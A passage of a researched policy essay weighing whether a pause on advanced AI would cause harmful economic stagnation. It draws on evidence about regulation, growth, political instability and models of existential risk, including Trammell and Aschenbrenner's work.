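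Safety rules explain part of this increase. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues divided the cost of a standard American design into 61 items in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the plant's physical components. According to a 1988 government cost database, the causes were a rush of new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, work that had to be redone, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Many of the other problems were reactions to the rules, so regulation's exact share of the increase is hard to determine. Poor building methods also raised costs. In recent projects, labour productivity has been as low as one thirteenth of what the industry expected.

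Other countries did better with the same basic technology. France built a long series of similar reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly within the series. In South Korea, construction costs fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, according to AEI's edition of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which covers 349 reactors in seven countries, concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. It notes that one company designs, builds and runs all of South Korea's reactors.

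*A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that these figures leave out interest, a large expense when a project takes a decade, and that the Breakthrough researchers chose their data selectively. Construction costs in France have also risen. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a French audit that put recent costs above $10,000 per kilowatt.

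China has kept down the cost of building nuclear plants. Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025), a summary of research on those costs, credits standard designs, Chinese-made components and coordinated industrial policy. The abstract of the paper itself, *China reins in the spiralling construction costs of nuclear power* (2025), even recommends strengthening regulation. Stable rules and repeated designs seem to matter more than how strict the rules are. American regulators and builders share the blame for requirements that kept changing after construction had begun.

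Even so, the direct effect on national growth was probably small. Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on electricity. If nuclear power had halved the price over 50 years, the saving would be about 1 percent of GDP, or 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. Very cheap power might also have created new industries, as J. Storrs Hall believes, but that effect can't be measured.

The stronger criticism of caution about nuclear power is that it caused deaths. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months, and it closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they attributed about 1,100 deaths a year to the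 additional air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. This was far more than the likely benefit from fewer accidents and less waste.

Germany's nuclear phase-out was meant to protect people, but it very probably killed some of them. The exact death toll depends on disputed estimates of how harmful air pollution is, and the harm falls as wind and solar power replace coal. The phase-out had little effect on growth, since its cost of €3–8 billion was at most 0.3 percent of German GDP, and GDP doesn't count deaths. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence that caution can be dangerous than that caution caused stagnation.

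Land-use rules may have done more economic damage than nuclear rules, because construction is a much larger industry. Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and three co-authors argued in 2024 that local planning rules keep building projects small, which keeps firms too small to spread the cost of machinery and research over thousands of houses. Builders' earlier productivity gains had often come from putting up whole suburbs at once, and their productivity fell after 1970 as the rules tightened. Areas with stricter rules also have smaller and less productive builders.

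This offers a reason for the timing, which Goolsbee and Syverson could not explain. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in construction productivity in many other countries, unless they tightened their rules too. Many land-use rules protect views, parking and house prices rather than safety, so they are weak evidence about caution towards dangerous technology.

### Could growth stop altogether?

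Thiel's phrase "total stagnation" suggests an economy that stops growing. That happens in a model in *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022), which examines how a shrinking population would affect the supply of ideas. When Jones wrote the paper, women in rich countries were having about 1.7 children each on average, below the slightly more than two needed for a stable population.

In the simplest version everyone has a small chance of producing an idea, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks at a rate *η* per year, growth shrinks at the same rate:

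growth in year *t* = *g* × e^(−*ηt*)

Here *g* is growth today. Adding up all future growth gives a finite total, *g*/*η*, so income per person approaches a ceiling:

final income ÷ income today = e^(*g*/*η*)

With growth of 1 percent and a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, income can rise to at most about 2.7 times (e¹) today's level. If ideas also get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured, the limit is only 60 to 90 percent above today's income. Knowledge stops advancing while the population shrinks towards zero, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet" outcome. A small but stable population would avoid it, because even a few people would keep adding ideas, though at a slowing rate.

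In Jones's model, a government that raises birth rates early enough can restore growth in both population and income. But if it waits until TFP growth has dropped below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that it is no longer worth raising more children for the ideas they would produce.

Jones stressed that this was not a forecast. Research effort can grow for a long time without population growth. In the United States it rose 23-fold from the 1930s while the population rose less than threefold, and China and India could still train many more scientists. But the share of people who go into research can't rise forever, so this only postpones the problem. He also suggested that AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising as the population falls. This is probably the best argument for AI as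 a remedy for long-run stagnation, because it doesn't assume that technology has failed since 1970. But the effect takes generations, so it gives little reason to refuse a delay of a few years.

### How much does each explanation account for?

Population decline can't explain past slowdowns, because the American population kept growing. Baily and colleagues say that no consensus has emerged on what caused the slowdown around 1973. Besides regulation, possible causes include higher oil prices, slower growth in research spending, strikes and the end of highway building. Gordon's explanation fits the broad pattern best, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas probably added a slow drag, but there is no reliable estimate of how much either contributed.

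The later slowdown is easier to break down by cause. Vollrath attributes 1.00 of the 1.25-point fall in the growth of income per person to smaller families, ageing and the shift to services. Goldin and colleagues estimate that growth in American output per hour slowed by 1.61 points after 2005. They attribute 0.70 points to weaker growth in capital per worker, which was partly due to the financial crisis, and 0.38 to slower movement of business towards more efficient firms. Smaller amounts come from measurement error, slower growth in trade, and weaker spillovers from assets such as software and research. Together these explain slightly more than the whole slowdown, but the plausible total ranges from 15 to 195 percent of it. They made no separate estimate for technology or regulation, so either could still have mattered.

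Regulation of construction and nuclear power, the two test cases, explains roughly a sixth of the slowdown at most. Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate implies that better construction productivity would have added 0.18 percentage points a year to national growth. Cheap nuclear power would have added another 0.02, for a total of 0.20, compared with a 1.2-point fall in the growth of output per hour after 1970 in Gordon's data. Even this total assumes that rules caused all of construction's decline. Regulation of other industries could raise it, especially in medicine, where much of the harm would be to people's health rather than to GDP.

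Rules about AI did not cause the slowdown, because the first laws aimed at advanced AI date from the 2020s, half a century after growth first slowed. Restrictions on AI could still prolong slow growth.

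## Does slow growth make societies more dangerous?

The second premise of the stagnation argument is that a long period of slow progress is dangerous, and its advocates mostly worry about the political effects. They argue that when an economy barely grows, one group can gain much only if another loses. Politics then becomes a fight over how to divide what there is, and trust and democracy weaken. The country becomes more likely to fall to a tyrant or start a war, which nuclear weapons could turn into an existential catastrophe. Some evidence supports the early steps, but the strongest evidence is about sudden slumps. Delaying AI would instead prolong slow growth, which seems to have much weaker political effects.

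### Why growth might keep the peace

If two groups have equal incomes and one is powerful enough to secure a rise of 4 percent a year, the other still gains 1.4 percent when average income grows by 2.7 percent, but loses 1 percent when average income grows by only 1.5 percent. Slow growth makes conflicts like this one more common, even though total income still rises. Every gain requires somebody else's loss only when growth stops altogether.

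Thiel told Ross Douthat in 2025 that a society without growth unravels. He defines the middle class as people who expect their children to do better than they did. By that standard, a country where only half of children out-earn their parents is in trouble.

Benjamin Friedman, an economist at Harvard University, made the fullest case that slow growth makes societies more dangerous in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. He argued that people compare their income with what they used to earn and with what others earn. When most people live better than they used to, they care less about their rank and are more willing to help the poor and accept minorities and immigrants. When incomes stall, people can feel successful only by staying ahead of someone else. Friedman thought that the rate of growth mattered more than the level of income, so even a rich country is at risk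 when its growth stalls. A review on Equitable Growth's website compares society in his account to a bicycle that falls over when it stops, whether the cause is stagnation or a depression.

Friedman draws his evidence from the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. For instance, American states passed many of their racial segregation laws during the hard times of the late 1800s, and Congress passed the civil rights laws during the boom of the 1960s. His main exception is the Great Depression, which helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany but in the United States led to the New Deal, which greatly expanded aid to the poor. Friedman claimed only that growth has good effects "more often than not". A review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), found some of his evidence unconvincing.

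The American record since 1970 fits the theory poorly. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 20 percent in 1968 to 94 percent in 2021, through decades of slow growth. Tolerance might have risen further if the economy had grown faster. Trust in the federal government did collapse, but most of the fall came between 1964 and 1974, mainly in years of fast growth. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal are more obvious causes.

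### Do people who grow up with slow growth think differently?

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues tested the psychological step directly. They asked 20,400 US residents whether gains for one group tend to come at the expense of others in four settings: trade between countries, citizens and non-citizens, ethnic groups, and income classes. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which had an average of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

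Respondents also placed their own household and their parents' household on a five-step income scale, from far below average to far above it. Each step up from parents to respondent was associated with a score 0.022 lower, or 0.044 lower among people with the same current income. These differences are between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. But the scale measures a family's income relative to other families, and growth that makes every family richer can't move them all up the scale. This result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of national growth.

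Their birth-year data come closer to the question. Older Americans, who grew up while the incomes of the poorer half rose quickly, think in less zero-sum terms than younger ones. They might do so simply because they are older, however. To separate the two explanations, Chinoy and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries with different growth histories. Using 91,029 responses, they compared zero-sum beliefs with the growth of GDP per person in the first 20 years of each respondent's life, allowing for age, sex, birth year, country and the date of the survey:

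change in zero-sum score = −0.372 × change in average annual growth

An extra percentage point of growth enters this formula as 0.01, so growing up with it for 20 years lowers the score by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A slowdown of 1.2 points, the size of the American one after 1970, would raise the score by about 0.0045. This evidence suits the question because it covers decades of growth rather than a single bad year. The link is statistically clear but very small.

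The politics of zero-sum beliefs are also mixed. Chinoy and colleagues found that people who hold them favour more redistribution, more affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration, and lean slightly towards the Democratic Party. Voters can hold any of these views without endangering democracy. The paper cites earlier research linking zero-sum thinking with distrust of democratic institutions in the United States and Britain, but distrust falls far short of war or dictatorship.

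### Slumps, elections and armed conflict

The evidence on slumps is stronger. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examines what happened after banking crises, using the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote typically rose by about 30 percent, for example from 10 percent to 13. Far-left parties did not gain as much. Street protests became much more common, and governments had smaller majorities.

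Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect. Because banking crises might simply be deeper, Funke and his co-authors also compared them with severe economic collapses that involved no financial crash. The political effects were again much larger after financial crises, so lost income cannot be the main cause. Anger at bankers and bailouts may matter more, and decades of slow growth need not produce that anger. The effects also fade. Cohen-Setton, in a survey of this research for the think tank Bruegel, notes that far-right voting was back near its historical average a decade after a crisis. But a decade can be long enough for permanent damage, as it was in Germany after 1930.

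The best-known study of income and armed conflict also measures the effects of short shocks. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti examined 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. War damages economies, so they could not simply compare growth with fighting. They used changes in growth that followed from changes in rainfall, which affects farm incomes but is not caused by war. They reported in 2004 that a drop of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. In 2011 the economist Antonio Ciccone found no link between rainfall and conflict in newer data, so the result is fragile. Even if it is correct, it applies to bad years in poor farming countries and does not show whether rich states with nuclear weapons become more aggressive after 30 years of growth at 1.5 percent.

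### Public debt and pensions

Slow growth does more predictable harm to public finances. Governments have promised pensions and health care to ageing populations, and they collect less tax to pay for them when the economy grows slowly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, has estimated how much productivity matters. In the 2023 edition of CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, federal debt rises from 98 percent of GDP in 2023 to these levels in 2053:

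| TFP growth | Debt in 2053, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year faster than expected | 137 |
| As expected | 181 |
| 0.5 points a year slower than expected | 228 |

Changing TFP growth by half a percentage point a year, which is close to the whole American rate in 2007–2019, moves the debt by nearly half of GDP in either direction. Yet debt rises a good deal even in the best of the three cases, because most of the problem comes from taxes and spending rather than productivity. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, discuss a newer baseline that is similar, with debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056. They calculate that debt would reach 211 percent if Congress extended temporary tax cuts and maintained government services.

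How fast would the economy have to grow to stop the debt rising? The arithmetic starts from an identity:

debt ratio next year = (debt + deficit) ÷ next year's GDP

American debt is now about equal to GDP. With a deficit of 7 percent of GDP, the ratio of debt to GDP stays level only if GDP in dollars also grows by 7 percent, or about 5 percent after subtracting 2 percent inflation. Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director, gave a similar rough estimate of 5–6 percent in October 2026, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that 3 percent would be enough (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

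The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) gives a lower figure, 3.3 percent, because it assumes that faster growth would also shrink the deficit. Since the workforce is barely growing, even this would require TFP to grow about 2.5 percent a year, compared with a post-war ten-year record of 1.9 percent. If AI replaced many workers, most of the new income could go to owners of capital, who pay lower tax rates, and the growth needed would then be even higher.

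AI could help without solving the problem. *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports an estimate that productivity gains from AI could cut federal deficits by $2.2 trillion, but adds that longer lives, a shrinking workforce and an AI arms race could offset some of the savings. According to AEI, Social Security's retirement fund will run out in 2032, after which incoming taxes will not cover full benefits. Faster growth would only partly close that gap, because it brings in more tax but also raises wages, and new retirees' pensions depend on the wages they earned.

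A short delay to AI would make little difference to any of this. The Committee estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would lower the debt in 2036 by 1.6 percent of GDP. On that basis, if AI could add 0.5 points a year from now on, a five-year delay would leave the debt in 2036 roughly 5 percent of GDP higher, and going without AI permanently would cost far more.

Debt becomes dangerous mainly if lenders lose confidence. Swagel describes a loop in which higher interest rates widen the deficit, which adds to the debt, which pushes up interest rates again. This loop could end in a financial crisis, which would link slow growth to the political damage that Funke and colleagues measured. But they studied banking crises and excluded government defaults, so the link is a guess. Japan's government owes more than 200 percent of GDP and has so far avoided such a crisis.

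### Would fear of catastrophe lead to a world state?

Thiel also claims that people afraid of catastrophe will accept a world government that then stops technological progress. He made this argument in the interview with Douthat and in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, using the Christian figure of the Antichrist, a false saviour who rules the world before its end. In his version, the Antichrist wins power by talking constantly about nuclear war, climate change and AI, and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament.

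Thiel's argument can be made without the theology. Stopping a dangerous technology everywhere requires worldwide power. A world state with that power could last a very long time, because no rival could outcompete it and its subjects would have no other country to flee to. The idea that safety might require such power predates Thiel's argument. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how civilisation could survive an invention that let small groups destroy it. He discussed much stronger global government and surveillance of nearly everyone as possible answers, though he did not claim that the world had yet reached that point.

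How far this applies to AI depends on how long and complete the restraint would be. A pause of a few months by the leading companies needs no new international body. A pause of several years would probably require the United States and China to agree, and to let inspectors into chip factories and large data centres. The inspections would be intrusive for a few companies but hardly noticeable to anyone else, because companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town.

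Under a permanent worldwide ban, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller machines, eventually including those in ordinary offices and homes, because the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls every year. Max Hodak's phrase "an exhaustive surveillance state" is a fair warning about such a ban, but it describes a two-year pause poorly.

Nuclear weapons are a partial test of whether fear of a technology leads to world government. In 1946 a group of atomic scientists published *One World or None*, and the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused. Countries instead set up an agency with inspectors and signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and after more than half a century neither has become a government. Thiel can fairly reply that fear of nuclear technology held back nuclear power even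 without a world state. The inspectors also failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. If a single illegal AI project could destroy civilisation, a system as unreliable as the nuclear one would not be enough, and the pressure for a stronger one would grow.

Two common objections to restraint are also in tension. Cowen thinks governments will not even be able to agree to slow down, while Thiel fears they will cooperate so well that they form a single state. Either could happen, but the more likely one is, the less we need to worry about the other.

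The comparison should still include the risk of lasting tyranny, because a world dictatorship that never ended would be an existential catastrophe. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable, since competition from freer countries helped to end earlier totalitarian states. He estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that one will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. Anyone designing a pause therefore has good reason to give it an end date and keep its inspectors' powers narrow.

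But advanced AI could also make tyranny easier. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders, and AI systems could replace many of them. Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might welcome the tools that Palantir builds. Thiel answered that this was not what he was doing, but that doesn't settle whether someone else could use such tools that way. A halt to AI and a race to build it could each lead to lasting tyranny, so we can't choose between them on the fear of tyranny alone.

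### Stagnant countries and aggressive ones

Japan is the most important counterexample to the claim that slow growth breaks societies. Its property and stock prices collapsed around 1990, a banking crisis followed, and income per person has since grown by less than 1 percent a year. Yet Japan remained a peaceful democracy, and police-recorded crime fell by about 80 percent between 2002 and 2021. Italy's economy did even worse, with income per person about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Italians have elected populists, whom they can still vote out of office.

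Neither country's experience shows that stagnation is harmless. Japan has an old population and relatively little immigration, which probably make its politics calmer. Even so, Sanseito, a party that campaigns against immigration, won 14 upper house seats in July 2025, after prices had risen faster than wages. Both countries also benefited from foreign inventions, export markets abroad and American military protection, so a world in which every country stagnated might be less stable. But if slow growth alone could make a rich democracy fail, 30 years of it should have done more damage in Japan.

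Several of the most aggressive states of the last century were growing fast. German steel output overtook Britain's in the 1890s, two decades before the First World War. Japan's economy grew by roughly 5 percent a year in the 1930s, while its army invaded Manchuria and then the rest of China. The Nazis illustrate the dangers of both slumps and growth. Their vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, during a terrible slump, but they started a war only after six years of rapid growth, much of it from rearmament. Growth gives a government the money and factories for war. When one country grows faster than its rivals, the balance of power also shifts, which can tempt the rising country to attack or its rivals to strike first.

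### Could rapid growth be more dangerous?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1963 that rapid growth is itself destabilising. It moves people into new places and occupations, breaks up the communities that supported them, and makes some people rich before they have political influence to match. It can also increase the number of people getting poorer even while average income rises, because new methods ruin those who depend on old ones.

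Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig reported in 2021 that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Robots spread over decades and mostly affected factory work. Advanced AI could affect far more people within a few years, including many educated professionals, who could organise politically more easily than factory workers. Rapid growth would at least give governments the money to compensate the people affected.

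An AI boom could also produce a financial crisis, the one kind of slump with large measured effects on elections. Ma reports that the companies building data centres are borrowing so heavily that they compete with the US government for lenders. If AI earned less than those companies expect, some of them would default on their loans. An abrupt ban could also cause defaults, so governments that want a pause have a reason to announce it early and phase it in.

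Who receives the income may matter more for peace than how fast it grows. In a 2013 study of the civil war in Colombia, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that violence increased in coffee-growing areas when the price of coffee fell, because coffee employs many people and lower wages made joining an armed group more attractive. Violence also increased in oil-producing areas when the price of oil rose, because oil employs few people and armed groups fought over the revenue. AI-led growth would resemble a rise in coffee prices if it raised most people's wages, or a rise in oil prices if the income went mainly to whoever controlled a small number of data centres. The share of American output that goes to workers is now at a record low, which makes the second outcome harder to dismiss.

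## Can standing still raise the chance of human extinction?

Standing still can, in principle, raise the chance of human extinction. If the world already has technologies that could destroy it, each extra year at the present level of development adds to the risk of disaster, even if politics stays calm. The cumulative risk approaches certainty over thousands of years but is probably about 1 percent or less over ten, so a decade's pause could be worth the risk if it made the arrival of advanced AI slightly safer.

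### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in the 1990s about civilisations that discover science and soon afterwards build things that could destroy them. Some set limits early enough and "safely pass through the time of perils", and the others perish. On this view, humanity's risk of existential catastrophe is high now and may stay high for a few centuries, but will become very low if we survive that long. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

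It isn't obvious why the danger should drop, since new technology created it and more is coming. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers three possible reasons. The first is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would make the risk many times smaller. The second is that people will settle other planets, as others expect. That would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about one in ten thousand per century, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably follow the settlers. The third is that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad has doubts about this too, but he counts it among the best arguments available.

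William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to stagnation in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He worried that technological progress could stop for centuries or millennia, because each advance takes more research than the last and populations are starting to shrink. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises his argument that staying at today's level of technology for millennia would create many chances for world destruction, because people can already build nuclear weapons and engineer diseases but have no reliable defence against either.

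Elsewhere in the book, however, MacAskill argues that nuclear war, global warming or a pandemic would be unlikely to kill everyone, since places such as New Zealand might escape the worst. He thinks the survivors could probably rebuild, although there may be only enough easily mined coal left for one more industrial revolution. A long stagnation might therefore bring several terrible disasters before one that ended humanity.

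MacAskill was writing about stagnation lasting many generations, far longer than a pause of a few years. He has also changed his mind about how soon AI will arrive. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. If AI does arrive that soon, millennia of stagnation are unlikely unless governments impose them.

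### Why a constant danger becomes a certainty

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Aschenbrenner wrote the first draft (2019) as a student at Columbia University. The December 2024 version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives the fullest account.

The model starts from the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rates of all the years in a period gives the cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving the period is:

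chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. That chance falls to 37 percent over a thousand years and to about 0.005 percent, or one in 22,000, over ten thousand years.

Any constant hazard rate above zero eventually leads to extinction, because the cumulative risk grows without limit. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite. Suppose the rate is 0.1 percent a year this century and then halves every century. Summed by century, the cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent.

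A permanent halt to technology would keep the hazard where it is. Going back to a safer level of technology would not solve the problem either if people then developed the same technologies again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such resets kept happening, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

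### Why faster progress need not add to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a danger that depends on the present level of technology "state risk". The existence of nuclear weapons is an example, because the danger continues for as long as countries keep them and have no reliable protection. If all risk is of this kind, the total depends on how long the world spends at each level:

cumulative risk = the sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent there)

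Suppose the world must go through 50 years with an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and 50 years at 0.3 percent a year before it becomes safe. The annual risks add up to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, which gives an 82 percent chance of survival. If all technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the total falls to 0.10, and the chance of survival rises to 90 percent.

Growth starts the more dangerous stage 25 years sooner, so for a while it makes life riskier for people alive at the time. Someone who cares mostly about the next few decades could reasonably prefer to slow down. The benefit goes to later generations, who are more likely to exist.

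If technology never becomes safe, the cumulative risk is infinite at any speed. Catastrophe is then certain, though acceleration can make it come sooner. So along a fixed path of technology, acceleration either lowers the cumulative state risk or leaves the final outcome unchanged.

### Can a richer world afford to be safe?

The argument so far gives no reason to expect a safe stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption in return for safety:

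consumption = *A* × *x*

hazard rate = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and *x* is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest by, for example, banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect new diseases.

In the paper's illustration, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology (*A*) doubles and *x* stays the same, the hazard doubles too. But growth also lets people keep their consumption at its old level and put the entire gain into safety. In that case, *A* doubles and *x* halves, so the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼ and falls by half.

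Whether they take up enough of that option depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with *γ* (gamma), the curvature of the utility function, which converts consumption into well-being. The value of one more dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −*γ*. With *γ* = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. With *γ* = 1.5, doubling consumption reduces that value to 35 percent of what it was.

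When *γ* is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so each further 1 percent of consumption adds less and less, while being alive remains worth a great deal. The planner therefore gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. When *γ* is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain even with the best possible policy. At exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite. Below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

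Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a standard value in economics, and cite several studies that support a value above 1. But those studies are about how people work, save and spend, so applying their results to human extinction is a large extrapolation.

With *γ* above 1, the hazard first rises and then falls. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technologies because they badly want the income. Once they are richer, they can be more careful. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries developed. Pollution has followed a similar course in some rich countries.

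In the illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and then slowly declines. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent.

This result requires large sacrifices. The model's equations imply that, 125 years from now, people would consume less than 30 percent of what their technology allowed. Once the sacrifices begin, consumption grows by less than 0.8 percent a year, about half the rate at which American output per hour grew between 1970 and 2014. In this model, a society becomes safe by getting rich and then accepting slow growth in living standards for centuries.

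*AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to argue that faster AI development is the solution to AI risk. The paper gives this claim limited support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that the paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

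### What would a ten-year standstill cost?

To show the size of the effect, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine that all technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead. The world skips ten years in which the hazard would have started at 0.1 percent and risen by 2 percent a year:

risk avoided = 0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.011

new chance of survival = 65% × e^0.011 ≈ 65.7%

The leap adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival.

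Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't calculate the opposite case, in which all technology stands still for ten years and then continues as before, but the same formula applies. Ten extra years at 0.1 percent a year add 0.01 to the cumulative risk, which lowers the chance of survival from 65 percent to about 64.4 percent.

A standstill of this kind improves humanity's overall chance of survival if it lowers the danger of the move to advanced AI by more than about one percentage point. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives on schedule. If ten years of preparation reduce that to 9.1 percent, the overall chance of survival stays about the same. If they reduce it to 5 percent, the reduction is about five times the risk that the standstill adds. But someone who puts the danger from AI below 1 percent can't justify the standstill on these grounds, because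 even removing all of that danger would not offset the added risk.

The break-even point depends heavily on the hazard rate, and nobody knows what that is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 0.1 percent to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. Ord's estimates suggest a range. He puts the existential risk from climate change over the next century at one in a thousand, and gives the same figure for nuclear war. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe during a standstill:

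| Yearly hazard | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% (Ord, nuclear war and climate change only) | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.18% (Ord, all risks) | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 17% |

The lowest figure in the table is probably too low, because it leaves out engineered diseases. The highest is probably too high, because it includes risks from advanced AI and other technologies that don't exist yet, which a standstill would prevent from being built. Natural disasters add little to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the chance of such disasters causing human extinction below one in 870,000 a year.

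Unlike a standstill in all technology, a pause only in AI would let researchers continue developing vaccines and other protections, so the hazard might fall during the pause. But they would have to work without more capable AI, which might have produced better protections sooner. The calculation also considers only whether humanity survives, so it leaves out, for example, the people who would die waiting for new medicines.

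On the same figures, a world permanently halted at an annual risk of 0.1 percent would be less dangerous each year than the growing world for more than a century, because growth raises the risk to a peak before lowering it. The halted world's cumulative risk would remain lower for more than 250 years, but would then become higher. Its chance of survival would eventually fall towards zero, while the growing world's would stay at 65 percent. The case against a halt in this model therefore rests almost entirely on the interests of people who will live centuries from now. A halt that later generations could lift after 50 or 100 years would look much less dangerous than a permanent one.

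Growth that never stops can still be too slow. With the illustration's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever. Steady growth of 1 percent a year is enough, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any power of time, but adding the same amount of technology every year is not.

### When faster progress makes things worse

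Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for state risk holds only if every technology that affects the danger speeds up by the same proportion. They give an example in which this fails. Suppose that the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, and that the safety factor improves with the calendar however fast technology moves:

hazard rate = *A* × 1 ÷ (1 + *t*)²

If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as 1 + *t* to the power 1.5 instead, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, because the faster growth makes dangerous capabilities outpace the means of controlling them.

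Some kinds of safety take time to develop, however fast technology advances. Governments must negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and engineers learn about rare failures by watching a system for years. Other kinds speed up along with technology, since better computers help defenders too. For a policy that would speed up or slow down AI alone, the balance between these two kinds of safety matters much more than the general result about growth.

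The model also changes if the danger comes from moving to a new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk". For example, an experiment might go disastrously wrong, but once it has gone well, that danger is over. If every new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, the total risk depends on how many the world adopts. Adopting them sooner or later makes no difference to the total, but stopping before the next one avoids its risk.

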